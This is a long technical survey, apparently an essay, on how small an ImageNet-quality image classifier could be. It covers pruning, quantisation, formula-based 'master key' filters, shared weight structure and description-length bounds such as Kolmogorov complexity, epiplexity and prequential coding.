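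| History, 2020 | MCUNet | up to 2 MB | 70.7% |
| 2026 | Transformer with one repeated block | 8.6 MB | 77.9% |
| 2026 | STResNet, 3.99 million weights | 4.0 MB | 71.6% |
| 2026 | STResNet, 1.5 million weights | 1.5 MB | 66.7% |
| 2026 | STResNet, under 1 million weights | under 1 MB | 58.8% |

The 2026 networks, which are examples and not necessarily the best of their size, don't beat the compressed networks of 2018 to 2020. One reason is that the older networks use far fewer than 8 bits per weight.

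Whether anyone has met the hundredfold claim depends on which CNN is used for comparison. In the next table, the limit for each CNN is 1 per cent of its size at 32 bits per weight. The last column gives the best accuracy of any network in the table above that fits within that limit.

| CNN to match | Its accuracy | Limit | Best accuracy within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 2.4 MB | 70.9% |
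| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 5.5 MB | 78.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 1.0 MB | at most 70.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 84.1% | 3.5 MB | 78.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.7% | 0.2 MB | – |

A trained classifier can match AlexNet or VGG-16 with a small fraction of the memory. EfficientNet-B3 at 3.3 MB is about 170 times smaller than VGG-16 and seven points more accurate. At equal or better accuracy, the memory saving is only about 31-fold against ResNet-50 and about sixfold against EfficientNet-B0.

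The thought experiment doesn't specify which CNN the classifier has to match. A hundredfold saving was achieved several years ago over ordinary networks that nobody had tried to make small, such as VGG-16, but is still unproven over the most compact networks available. The savings came from several separate ideas, which agrees with the post author's remark that insights arrive slowly, though getting from AlexNet to a compressed SqueezeNet took only four years.

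### What a smaller network gets wrong

Two networks with the same accuracy can fail on different pictures. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for such differences between pruned and unpruned networks. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 30 times at each of several levels of pruning, then tested whether each category's accuracy had changed by more or less than the overall accuracy. They also counted the pictures for which the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differed from the most common answer among the 30 unpruned ones.

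| Treatment | Top-1 accuracy | Categories affected | Pictures with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16 bits per weight | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8 bits per weight (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

Some of these changes are probably due to chance. The test for each category had a 5 per cent false alarm rate, so about 50 of the thousand categories would look affected even if compression did nothing. Storing the weights at 16 bits barely changes them, yet it appears to affect 58 categories and about 2,000 pictures. The effects of heavy pruning are well above this level. At 70 per cent pruning, overall accuracy falls by less than two points, but in more than a third of the categories the change differs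 from the average. Some of these categories did better than the average, but the losses were larger than the gains.

Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine 1,230 pictures without telling them which ones had changed answers. The participants judged that 44 per cent of the pictures with changed answers required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9 per cent of the others. They found more than one object in 59 per cent, compared with 40 per cent of the others, and a wrong or inadequate label on 20 per cent, compared with 9 per cent.

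Pruning therefore seems to do the most harm to fine distinctions, such as between a tabby and a tiger cat, and less to coarse ones, such as between a cat and a mug. This supports the view that fine distinctions take up much of the memory. But some of the lost accuracy is on pictures with doubtful labels, and a classifier doesn't need that accuracy. The unpruned networks were only about 40 per cent accurate on the pictures where pruning changed the answer, so many of them were difficult from the start.

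Hooker and colleagues also tested the pruned networks on pictures with added blur, noise or fog, and on unaltered photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers. The pruned networks lost more accuracy than the unpruned ones, and the gap grew with the amount of pruning. This partly supports the post author's worry that removing redundant weights makes a network less robust. Some other compressed networks are reportedly more robust than the originals, so the effect may depend on the compression method.

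### Fewer categories

A network that only has to detect cats could be smaller than one that distinguishes a thousand categories, but how much smaller depends on where its weights are. SqueezeNet's final layer has 513 weights and biases for each of its thousand categories, or 513,000 in total, 41 per cent of the network. With two categories, cat and no cat, the layer would need only 1,026. The other 735,424 weights compute features that all the categories share, so reducing the number of categories doesn't automatically remove any of them.

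The usual two-category test is to detect whether a picture contains a person. The standard data set for small devices was Visual Wake Words, and *Wake Vision* (2024) introduced a much larger one for the same task. Such devices can use person detection to control when something that uses more power is switched on. A common choice of network is the narrowest version of MobileNet, the predecessor of MobileNetV2. It has about 470,000 weights with a thousand categories and about 213,000 with two. At 8 bits each, the weights of the two-category version take up 0.2 MB. Comparable figures for cat detectors are hard to find. Viola and Jones's face detector, at an estimated 90 kilobytes, suggests that a cat detector could be smaller than 0.2 MB if the cat always faced the camera.

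*On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller* (2026) describes a network that sorts pictures of 64 by 64 pixels into three categories using 20,595 weights, or 82 kilobytes at 32 bits each. The same design needs about 82,000 weights for pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, still with three categories. Some of this growth comes from the design rather than the task, because the final layers connect to every position in the picture, as VGG-16's do.

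*A 1Mb mixed-precision quantized encoder for image classification and patch-based compression* (Nguyen, Guicquero and Sicard, 2025) reports 87.5 per cent accuracy on the ten categories of CIFAR-10. Its encoder takes up one megabit, about 125 kilobytes, and uses between one and three bits per weight.

A task with few categories can need as much memory as a much broader one if the categories look alike. *Energy Overhead in Sensor Nodes* (2025) tested small networks on the 200 bird species of the CUB data set. A quantised MobileNetV2 of 2.59 MB scored 71.65 per cent and MCUNet scored 70.29 per cent, almost the same as their scores on ImageNet, which has five times as many categories. Birds are harder to tell apart than most pairs of ImageNet categories, and CUB has far fewer training pictures.

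### Another factor of a hundred

MobileNetV2, at about 1 megabyte, is among the smallest networks that score above 70 per cent on ImageNet. Shrinking it another hundredfold would leave 10 kilobytes, or 80 bits for each of ImageNet's thousand categories, and those bits would also have to cover the shared features. SqueezeNet's final layer takes 78 kilobytes even after pruning and quantisation. A 10-kilobyte classifier would therefore need a much more compact way to tell categories apart, as well as a smaller set of features.

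The STResNets suggest that accuracy falls faster as networks approach that size. Cutting the weights from 3.99 to 3.0 million lowers accuracy by 1.6 points, cutting them to 1.5 million lowers it by another 3.3, and going below a million lowers it by another 7.9. A different kind of network might not follow this pattern, but SqueezeNet is still competitive, which suggests that progress at the smallest sizes has been slow.

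The most promising sign of much larger savings comes from easier tasks. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Kilobyte Models*, doesn't store a network's weights at all. The file contains a random seed, which is a single number that lets a program reproduce the same long series of random numbers on any device, and a short list z of learned numbers. To rebuild the weights θ, the program computes

θ = tanh(Wz + b)

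where the seed determines both the table of random numbers W and the starting weights b. (A small extra term is left out here.) Training changes only z. If z has 4,096 numbers of 4 bits each, it takes up 2,048 bytes, and the seed and a scaling factor add 12.

Dhayalkar tested this on small greyscale images of handwritten digits and clothing, with ten categories each. One of the networks has 538,081 weights, or 269 kilobytes at 4 bits each, so the 2-kilobyte file is about 130 times smaller. Accuracy on the digits fell from 99.12 to 98.45 per cent. But a network with a fifth of the weights did nearly as well when stored in the ordinary way, so the first network was larger than the task required.

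Dhayalkar also used the method to adapt a trained ResNet-50 to new tasks. In that case, the small file stores only the changes, so the device also needs the original network, which takes up 102 MB.

For networks trained from scratch, the method reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. With the same network and the same 2 kilobytes, accuracy on the clothing images fell from 91.47 to 88.16 per cent, about five times the loss on the digits. The loss would probably be far larger for colour photographs in a thousand categories.

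## Which parts of a trained network follow a formula

If a formula gives some of a network's weights, a program can compute them when it needs them, and the file can store the formula instead. Dhayalkar's kilobyte models do this by requiring every weight to come from a seed and a short list. Ordinary training doesn't require this, but some of the weights still end up close to values a formula would give. In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny these are the spatial filters, the 7 by 7 grids of weights that bring in information from neighbouring positions.

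### From thousands of filters to eight

Zahra Babaiee and her colleagues noticed that trained spatial filters look alike in networks that keep spatial filtering and channel mixing separate. They sorted millions of these filters by shape. In ConvNeXt V2 models, more than 95 per cent of the filters fell into a few groups, with shapes resembling either a small bell-shaped blob or the difference between two neighbouring blobs.

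Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, then looked for the smallest set of shapes that could stand in for all the others:

1. They trained an autoencoder, a network that squeezes each filter's 49 numbers into a single number between 0 and 1 and then tries to rebuild the filter from it.
2. They took 50 evenly spaced values between 0 and 1 and rebuilt a filter from each, which gave 50 candidate shapes.
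3. They replaced every filter in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with the closest match of the form af + b, where f is a candidate and a and b are two numbers chosen for that filter. For example, a row of weights 1, 3, 1 is the candidate row 0, 1, 0 with a = 2 and b = 1.
4. They removed the candidates one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal reduced accuracy least.

Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten candidates were left. The researchers then added four similar shapes around each of the ten best, repeated the search and ended up with eight, which they call master key filters.

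The table shows how accuracy changes when these shapes replace a network's own filters and nothing else changes. HorNet is a different design, and its filters were not used to choose the eight shapes.

| Network | Spatial filters | Original | 50 evenly spaced shapes | 10 evenly spaced shapes | The chosen 8 | 8 random shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Pico | 2,944 | 80.3% | 75.0% | 23.4% | 73.1% | 0.1% |
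| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 75.4% | 1.0% | 76.7% | 0.1% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 82.8% | 0.1% |
| HorNet Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3% | 79.4% | 66.3% | 76.0% | 1.0% |

ConvNeXt V2 Tiny loses about six points, probably because its other weights had adjusted to the exact original filters. Babaiee and colleagues therefore trained new networks in which the eight shapes never changed. These networks didn't need the scaling factor a, since the channel-mixing weights that follow can absorb it, so the only thing left to learn for each filter was a bias. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny reached 82.7 per cent this way, against 82.5 per cent with ordinary training and 82.9 per cent with a computationally demanding extra stage beforehand. HorNet Tiny reached 81.8 per cent, half a point below the original.

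### Blurring and taking differences

The eight shapes, 392 numbers in all, still came from a trained network. Lindeberg and colleagues asked whether a theory could have predicted them. Scale-space theory, which dates back to Taizo Iijima's work in 1962, starts from a few requirements for a vision system, such as that blurring a picture should never create new detail. These requirements imply that the first filters should be bell-shaped blurs, called Gaussians, and differences between blurred values. The theory also describes cells in the visual systems of mammals fairly well.

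A Gaussian filter replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it. The weight falls with distance in proportion to

e^(−(x² + y²)/2σ²)

where x and y are the horizontal and vertical distances and σ, the scale, sets how wide the blur is. The master key filters need very little blur. At the scale that Lindeberg and colleagues fitted to the eighth filter, about 0.6 of a grid step, the version of the formula for grids gives roughly half of the total weight to the central position and 9 per cent to each of its four nearest neighbours. Most of the 7 by 7 grid is almost empty.

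The other filters respond to change. Suppose a row of positions crosses from dark fur to a light stripe, with values 10, 10, 50 and 50. Subtracting each value from the next gives 0, 40 and 0, where the 40 marks the edge. Sharpening with a strength of one half and no blur exaggerates the edge by changing the two middle values to −10 and 70.

| Master key filters | What they compute | How many of the 6,624 filters |
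|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Difference between a position and its neighbour above, below, left or right | 674 (10%) |
| 5 and 6 | Difference between the two positions on either side, with more blur | 859 (13%) |
| 7 | Sharpening | 915 (14%) |
| 8 | Slight blur | 4,176 (63%) |

Every difference filter lines up with the rows or columns of the grid, but horizontal and vertical differences can be combined to measure change in any direction, such as across a tabby's stripes. Multiplying the horizontal difference by cos φ and the vertical one by sin φ, then adding them, gives the difference in direction φ. Lindeberg and colleagues warn that the network can't do exactly this, because each filter works on its own channel and the mixing step combines results from different channels. They suggest a ninth filter, for changes that involve both directions at once, but haven't tested it.

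The best of six ways of fitting the formula's scales to the learned shapes gave 65.70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-1K without retraining. The eight learned shapes gave 76.7 per cent, so the match isn't exact. Training with the filters frozen almost closed the gap. These figures are averages over three runs.

| Spatial filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 6,624 learned | 82.79% |
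| Eight learned shapes, frozen | 82.70% |
| Eight shapes from formulas, frozen | 82.55% |
| Eight shapes from formulas, with a learned scale for each filter | 82.61% |

The loss of 0.25 points amounts to about 125 of the 50,000 validation pictures. Learning the scales hardly helped, even though training produced widely different amounts of blur for different copies of the eighth filter. The kind of filter seems to matter more than its exact width.

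The formula network still relies partly on ordinary trained networks, although it uses only eight types of filter. Lindeberg and colleagues decided which channel gets which filter by looking at a fully trained network. They also took the starting values for the remaining weights from a network with freely learned filters that had already gone through the compute-intensive extra stage.

### What the formulas save

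Each block of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny has one spatial filter per channel, so the number of filters in the four stages is

3 × 96 + 3 × 192 + 9 × 384 + 3 × 768 = 6,624

The 6,624 filters have 49 weights each. That makes 324,576 weights, or 1.1 per cent of the network's 28.6 million. At 32 bits each, they take up 1.3 MB.

The formulas need 16 numbers: two scales for each of seven filters, and a scale and a strength for the sharpening filter. Recording which of the eight filters each channel uses takes 3 bits per channel. The total is about 2.5 kilobytes, roughly 500 times less than this part of the network took before. The whole network shrinks from 114.4 to 113.1 MB.

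This imbalance grows as networks get wider. A block with C channels has 49C spatial weights and about 8C² channel-mixing weights, because it expands the channels fourfold and then reduces them back to C. The ratio of spatial to mixing weights is therefore about 49/(8C), which is 6.4 per cent with 96 channels and 0.8 per cent with 768.

A hundredfold reduction of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny would leave 1.14 MB for the whole network. The learned spatial filters alone exceed that at 32 bits. Replacing them with formulas removes almost all the memory they use, but the rest of the network is still about a hundred times too large. Babaiee and colleagues wanted to know how much variety the filters need, and say they weren't trying to save memory.

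### Would other filters do as well?

Replacing the eight shapes with eight random ones reduces accuracy to chance. This is only limited evidence that the eight shapes are special, because the test swapped filters in a finished network without retraining its channel-mixing weights. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (Guth and Ménard, 2024) cites work by Cazenavette and colleagues in which networks that kept their random initial spatial filters and learned only the channel mixing performed about as well as fully trained ones.

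A network may be able to use many sets of filters, as long as each set has enough different filters and the channel mixing can adapt to them. Both random filters and the master key filters can be stored in little memory, since a seed of a few bytes can regenerate thousands of random filters and 16 numbers can generate the master key filters. In both cases, the spatial filters don't need to store anything learned from photographs.

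Other experiments fit this. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues split ImageNet into man-made and natural categories. They trained ConvNeXt Tiny on the man-made half, moved its spatial filters into a new network, froze them and trained everything else on the natural half. Accuracy was 86.9 per cent, the same as when the network learned its own filters. It stayed at 86.9 per cent when they used only the filters from the first three layers, repeated through the rest of the network, and was 86.2 per cent when they shuffled filters between layers.

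Frozen filters can even help when there are few training pictures. On a set of 37 cat and dog breeds with 3,680 training pictures, a small ConvNeXt trained in the usual way scored 36.3 per cent. It scored 66.4 per cent with the eight master key filters and 56.0 per cent with filters copied from an ImageNet network. A score of 36.3 per cent is very low for this test, so part of the gain may come from training settings that suit large data sets. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, the eight filters scored 0.6 points lower than ordinary training.

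Standard CNNs, in which each filter does spatial filtering and channel mixing at once, also have similar filters across tasks. In *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) collected more than 1.4 billion 3 by 3 filters from 647 published networks, trained on 71 data sets that included medical scans and astronomical images. They found few differences in filter shape between networks trained for different purposes. Many of those differences came from defective layers, whose filters were nearly all zero or nearly all alike. In about 10 per cent of the layers, more than half of the filters were close to zero. Networks too large for their task had more such layers, which helps to explain why pruning often reduces accuracy so little.

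### What the standard filters have in common

Separating the spatial part of a standard CNN from the rest takes some work. Guth and Ménard trained VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, on ImageNet with 7 by 7 filters. For each layer, they computed the covariance of the 49 filter positions, which measures how strongly the weights at each pair of positions tend to vary together. The eigenvectors of this covariance are the basic patterns whose weighted sums make up the layer's filters. A few of these patterns accounted for most of the variation.

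From the second layer onwards, these patterns were nearly the same in every layer. They were also the same with 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 filters, and in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They appeared even when Guth and Ménard gave the ImageNet photographs random labels, so that a cat might be labelled a mug. A network can only memorise such labels, which doesn't help it recognise other cats, so the patterns can't contain much knowledge of cats.

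Guth and Ménard then built a network with the patterns fixed in advance. Each layer applies the five main patterns and their negatives to every channel, and learns only how to combine the results. This recovers most of the original network's performance, but saves no memory compared with an ordinary 3 by 3 layer. With C channels in and out, the ordinary layer has 9C² weights, while the new one has 10C² because it combines ten filtered versions of every channel. For 256 channels, that is 655,360 weights instead of 589,824. The spatial patterns follow a simple rule, but the network still has to learn how much of each pattern to use for every pair of channels.

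### Comparing the channel mixing of two networks

Channel-mixing weights are harder to compare. If one network detects fur in channel 1 and stripes in channel 2, and another does the reverse, their next layers could do the same thing with weight tables that look different. This may also be why averaging the weights of similar blocks failed in Schroeder's experiment.

Guth and Ménard deal with this by showing both networks the same pictures. Let φ(x) and φ′(x) be the lists of numbers that the two networks compute for picture x at a given layer. They find the rotation or reflection A that brings Aφ(x) as close as possible to φ′(x) on average. In the example, A swaps the two channels. If w is the list of weights of a neuron in the first network's next layer, then Aw is the equivalent list for the second network. They compare the covariances of all the weights in a layer rather than matching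 neurons one by one. These covariances show which combinations of channels the layer's neurons use most.

After this alignment, networks trained on different pictures had similar main combinations of channels over a range of layers. Guth and Ménard found this by comparing networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and sets of ImageNet categories that didn't overlap, all with pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. The similarity faded towards the end of the network, where the weights have to suit the particular categories.

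Training on random labels greatly changed the channel mixing but not the spatial patterns. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the highest similarity expected, the channel mixing of networks trained on true and random labels scored only about 0.2. Two networks trained on different sets of random labels were much more similar to each other. What a network learns about real categories therefore shows up in the channel mixing, which also takes up most of the memory.

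The experiments by Babaiee and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether channel mixing is specialised. They took a small ConvNeXt trained on food photographs, froze its channel-mixing weights and retrained everything else on the same photographs. Accuracy fell from 87.6 to 63.6 per cent, even though the frozen weights had worked well for the same task. Babaiee and colleagues suspect that the new weights had trouble adjusting to the frozen ones. If so, the drop doesn't show that channel mixing is specialised.

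In ResNet-50, the two kinds of weight can't be separated. All 49 convolutional layers were trained on the man-made half of ImageNet, then frozen while the final layer was trained on the natural half. The network kept 92.5 per cent of its usual accuracy, so channel mixing learned from man-made objects mostly works for animals and plants too. Smaller ResNets kept considerably less.

Guth and Ménard conclude that networks might not need to learn the shared part, since a designer could build it in. That would save training, but built-in weights take up as many bytes as learned ones unless someone finds a formula for them. Even a formula would save little memory, because the shared part is mostly in the early layers, which hold few of the weights. In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, the blocks of the first two stages hold about 4 per cent of the weights, while the last three blocks hold half.

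### Random weights with the right statistics

It may be possible to describe channel mixing without a formula for each weight. Guth and Ménard took their method of alignment from *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023), which they wrote with Gaspar Rochette and Stéphane Mallat. That paper starts from the fact that training the same network twice, from different random weights, gives two different sets of weights that work about equally well, so the exact numbers can't all matter. The rainbow model treats each neuron's weights as a random draw from its layer's distribution, and in the simplest version training determines only the covariance of that distribution. For example, the covariance might show that neurons with a large weight for fur usually have a large weight for whiskers too.

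This could save memory. In the last stage of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, the step that expands 768 channels to 3,072 has 2,359,296 weights. A covariance for 768 inputs has 768 × 769/2 = 295,296 distinct numbers, about eight times fewer. Trained covariances are usually low rank, meaning a few directions account for most of what the layer has learned. If 50 directions were enough, 50 × 768 = 38,400 numbers would describe the layer, about 61 times fewer than its weights. A seed would reproduce the random draws, so they would not need to be stored.

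Guth and Ménard write that the covariances can be enough to generate new networks with similar performance. This is the closest this line of research has come to a compact description of channel mixing, but the figure of 50 directions is only an illustration. They found that the number of important directions rises with depth and with the variety of categories, so the saving would be smallest in the layers with the most weights.

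*A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* reports that the simplest version of the model, with Gaussian distributions, seems too restrictive for trained networks in general but holds approximately for designs that build in prior knowledge and limit what the network learns. Random draws also can't replace the final layer, because each of its lists of weights has to belong to a particular category. In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, that layer has 769,000 weights and biases, which take up 3.1 MB at 32 bits each. This is nearly three times the memory the whole network could use under the hundredfold claim.

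### Networks designed from a theory

One can also start with formulas and learn only the remaining parts of the network, rather than look for formulas in a finished one. Mallat's group has done this with wavelets, which are short wave-like patterns of several sizes and directions. A scattering network filters a picture with fixed wavelets, discards the exact position of each wave, and repeats the process on the result.

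In *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2021), Zarka, Guth and Mallat added learned channel mixing between these fixed steps. The network matched ResNet-18 on ImageNet, at about 70 per cent top-1 accuracy, with fewer layers. All of the spatial filters came from a formula, and only the channel-mixing weights and the final classifier were learned. The work on master key filters has the same division between formula-based spatial filters and learned channel mixing, but this paper reached it from theory, several years earlier.

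*White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (Yu, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) derives a kind of transformer, called CRATE, from a single objective for the whole network. The features should fall into a few compact groups, stay well spread out overall and consist mostly of zeros. Each layer carries out one step towards that objective, so its structure follows from the mathematics. The derivation also combines several tables of weights in an ordinary transformer into one, so CRATE has about a quarter as many weights as an ordinary transformer of the same width and number of layers.

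But the objective doesn't specify what the groups are, so the network has to learn them from photographs. CRATE-Base has 22.8 million learned weights and scored 70.8 per cent on ImageNet-1K, while an ordinary vision transformer with 22.1 million scored 72.4 per cent in the same comparison. A larger version of CRATE with 77.6 million weights reached only 71.3 per cent. CRATE-α, a successor from 2024, reached 85.1 per cent with a much larger network and more training photographs. EfficientNet-B0, with 5.3 million weights, is more accurate than any of the original CRATE networks, so knowing what each layer is for hasn't yet produced a smaller network than good engineering has.

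### Weights that many networks share

*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) examines about 1,100 trained models, including 500 vision transformers. It reports that a few shared directions in weight space account for most of the differences between models, even when they had learned different tasks.

This could save a lot of memory for someone who stores many networks. Suppose 500 networks with 86 million weights each were all mixtures of the same 16 lists of weights. Instead of 43 billion weights, one could store the 16 lists, which have 1.4 billion numbers in total, and 16 more numbers for each network. The collection would be about 31 times smaller. But someone who wants only one of these networks would still need either all its weights or the 16 lists, which together are 16 times its size.

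## How many bits the task requires

The search for formulas starts from networks that already exist. One can also ask how small any classifier could be, whatever its design.

A classifier's description length is the number of bits needed to write it down in an agreed format. This length depends heavily on the format. A million zero bits take up 125 kilobytes if a file lists them one by one, but only a few bytes if it holds an instruction to print them. Kolmogorov complexity avoids this problem by considering every possible program. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of bits and then stops. Switching to another programming language changes this length by at most a constant, roughly the size of a translator between the two languages. A translator of a few kilobytes is negligible beside a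 100 MB network but not beside a 10-kilobyte one.

### What nobody can prove

A single 200-kilobyte program that classified new photographs as well as EfficientNet-B0 would be enough to show that image recognition has a simple core, even if nobody understood how the program worked. Doubters can't expect an equally decisive proof that there is no simple core, because of a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

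A reliable system of proof can't prove any statement of the form "no program shorter than a million bits prints x", where x is a particular string. If it could, someone could write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first one that proves such a statement, and prints the x it mentions. This program needs only the code for the search and the number one million, which takes 20 bits. The program is therefore far shorter than a million bits, but it prints x, which contradicts the proof.

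The argument works for any length greater than that of the search program. Finzi and colleagues say that this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits, or roughly a kilobyte at most. A proof that every classifier as accurate as EfficientNet-B0 takes up at least a megabyte would exceed the limit, because it would imply that EfficientNet-B0's file has no description much shorter than a megabyte. Almost all long strings have no short description, but nobody can prove this of a particular long string, so the case that accurate classifiers need a lot of memory has to rest on indirect evidence.

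### Short programs that take too long

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs, so a short program might be too slow to use. A CNN's training code and random seed take up very little memory, and together with the training data they determine every weight, provided the computer repeats each step exactly. But a program that rebuilt the weights this way would also have to store the 193 gigabytes of ImageNet photographs.

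Rebuilding the weights would also take a long time. Training typically goes through every picture 300 times, for a total of 384 million showings. Each showing takes about three times as much computation as classifying a picture, because the computer also has to work out how to correct the weights. The program would therefore do as much computation as it takes to classify over a billion pictures before it could classify its first.

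*Requential Coding* (2026) describes a training recipe in which a teacher network trains on real data and guides a student network, which trains only on generated examples. The sender and the receiver draw the same random samples from the student, and the file records which sample the student should train on next. This takes few bits as long as the two networks' predictions are similar. If the student gives two answers equal odds and the teacher gives them 90 and 10 per cent, recording the choice takes about 0.53 bits plus some overhead, which becomes negligible in large batches. The receiver ends up with exactly the same student without needing the teacher or the original data, but has to repeat the student's whole training. For an image classifier, the receiver would also need pictures for the student to label.

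Finzi and colleagues demonstrate the trade-off between length and running time with a row of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours, and networks had to predict the row many steps later. One kind of network could work through the intermediate rows, which takes a lot of computation but requires learning little more than the rule. Another kind predicted the final row directly, so it had to learn how patterns travel along the row and collide. When computation was scarce, the direct network gave the shorter description. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step network suddenly did better, and the estimated length of the learned program fell sharply.

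A simple core for images might be short but slow to apply, like the rule for the cells. Finzi and colleagues think such cases are uncommon, and that for natural data more computation usually lets a network find more structure to learn.

The remaining question is whether a program of at most s bytes can match the accuracy of a chosen CNN while using at most t operations to classify a new picture. To meet the hundredfold claim against EfficientNet-B0, s would be 0.2 MB, and t might be the roughly 0.4 billion multiplications that EfficientNet-B0 uses.

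The pictures have to be new because the published test is easy to cheat. A program could get all 50,000 validation pictures right by storing their labels, which takes about 62 kilobytes. (There are ways to look up an answer without storing the pictures, as long as each picture is exactly the same as before.)

Chaitin's theorem is no longer an obstacle once there is a time limit. In principle, one could run every program of up to 200 kilobytes for the time allowed and check whether any is accurate enough. But there are more than 2 to the power of 1.6 million such programs, which is too many to ever run.

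### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure, called epiplexity, of how much structure an observer with limited computing time can learn from data. For classification, they consider all programs P that run within the time limit, and take the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(Y | X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and P(Y | X) is the probability it gives to the correct labels Y of the pictures X. The E means an average over the data sets that might have arisen. The second term is the number of bits needed to correct the program's predictions. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity, and the corrections measure whatever still looks random to an observer with that much time.

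This is close to the question about s and t, but the definition uses the best total instead of requiring a certain accuracy. The published estimates for images are also for a different task, predicting the pictures themselves. Finzi and colleagues compared web text, chess games and CIFAR-5M, a large set of small pictures. The pictures contained the most information in total but the least epiplexity, because more than 99 per cent of the information was unpredictable detail in individual pixels. This is mildly encouraging for anyone looking for a simple core. However, a network that predicts pixels may use few bits for what distinguishes a tabby from a tiger cat, because the distinction affects so few pixels.

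### The label budget

The information in ImageNet's labels is easier to count. Picking one of 1,000 categories takes log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97, bits, so simply listing the 1,281,167 training labels takes 12.8 million bits, or 1.6 MB.

At 32 bits per weight, EfficientNet-B0 is 13 times as large as this list of labels, and ConvNeXt-Tiny is about 70 times as large. Anyone with the photographs, the training code and the seed could rebuild either network from the list. So given the photographs, neither network has a description length much above 1.6 MB, and most of the bits in either file can't have come from the labels. Some of those bits reflect the random starting weights or redundancy, and others may hold information learned from the photographs.

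This doesn't show that a 1.6 MB classifier could be as accurate. A phone running the classifier doesn't have the training photographs, which hold far more information than their labels. Each photograph takes up 150,528 bytes at the usual size, while its label takes up just over one byte. The DINOv2 encoders learned very useful features from photographs without any labels, and what they learned could take up much more than 1.6 MB.

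The budget isn't a minimum either, since the compressed SqueezeNet takes up only 0.47 MB. Suppose that correcting its predictions takes an average of 3 bits per training label, or 0.48 MB in all. The network and corrections together then describe all the labels in 0.95 MB, well below 1.6 MB. A more accurate 1 MB network that needed only 2 bits per label would have a larger total, 1.32 MB. But with ten times as many labels, SqueezeNet's total would be 5.3 MB and the larger network's 4.2 MB. The network size that gives the smallest total therefore depends on the number of labels. Finzi and colleagues likewise expect epiplexity to grow with the data set.

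A classifier certainly needs a lot of memory to fit random labels. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) shows that the chance of shortening a list of random labels by more than about 20 bits is less than one in a million. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet with random labels, and it got 91 per cent of them right. Any network that does this has to hold about 1.4 MB of information about the labels. But it has learned nothing that helps with new pictures, so this minimum doesn't apply to real labels.

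### Coding labels with a network

Blier and Ollivier measured how far networks can compress the real labels. In their set-up, a sender and a receiver both have the pictures, but only the sender has the labels. If they also share a classifier, the sender can transmit each label in log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. A label takes 1 bit when p is 50 per cent and 0.15 bits when p is 90 per cent.

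But the receiver doesn't have the trained classifier, and sending it would take far more bits than sending the labels themselves. The 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10 take only 166,000 bits as a plain list, while a network with a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits. Even networks that engineers had compressed for phones took more than 14 million.

The sender can avoid transmitting any weights by using a prequential code. The sender transmits the first few labels as a plain list. Both sides then train the same network on those labels, with the same seed, and use it to code the next block. After each block, they retrain on all the labels sent so far. The code is inefficient at first, and on CIFAR-10 the best network only matched the plain list after 5,000 labels. It coded all 50,000 labels in 45,300 bits, or 5.7 kilobytes, and the fully trained network was 93.3 per cent accurate on new pictures.

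A network can reach 93 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with at most 5.7 kilobytes of information from the labels. Those 5.7 kilobytes are not enough to reproduce the classifier, because the receiver also needs the 50,000 pictures, which take up 154 MB uncompressed, and has to train the network many times.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, work out how much of such a code describes the network. From the code's length, they subtract the bits needed to send the labels if both sides had shared the final network from the start. The remainder, called the regret, is the number of extra bits used because the network is learned along the way. They prove that the average regret is at least the average description length of the trained weights, for a receiver who has the pictures and knows how likely the training method is to produce each possible set of weights.

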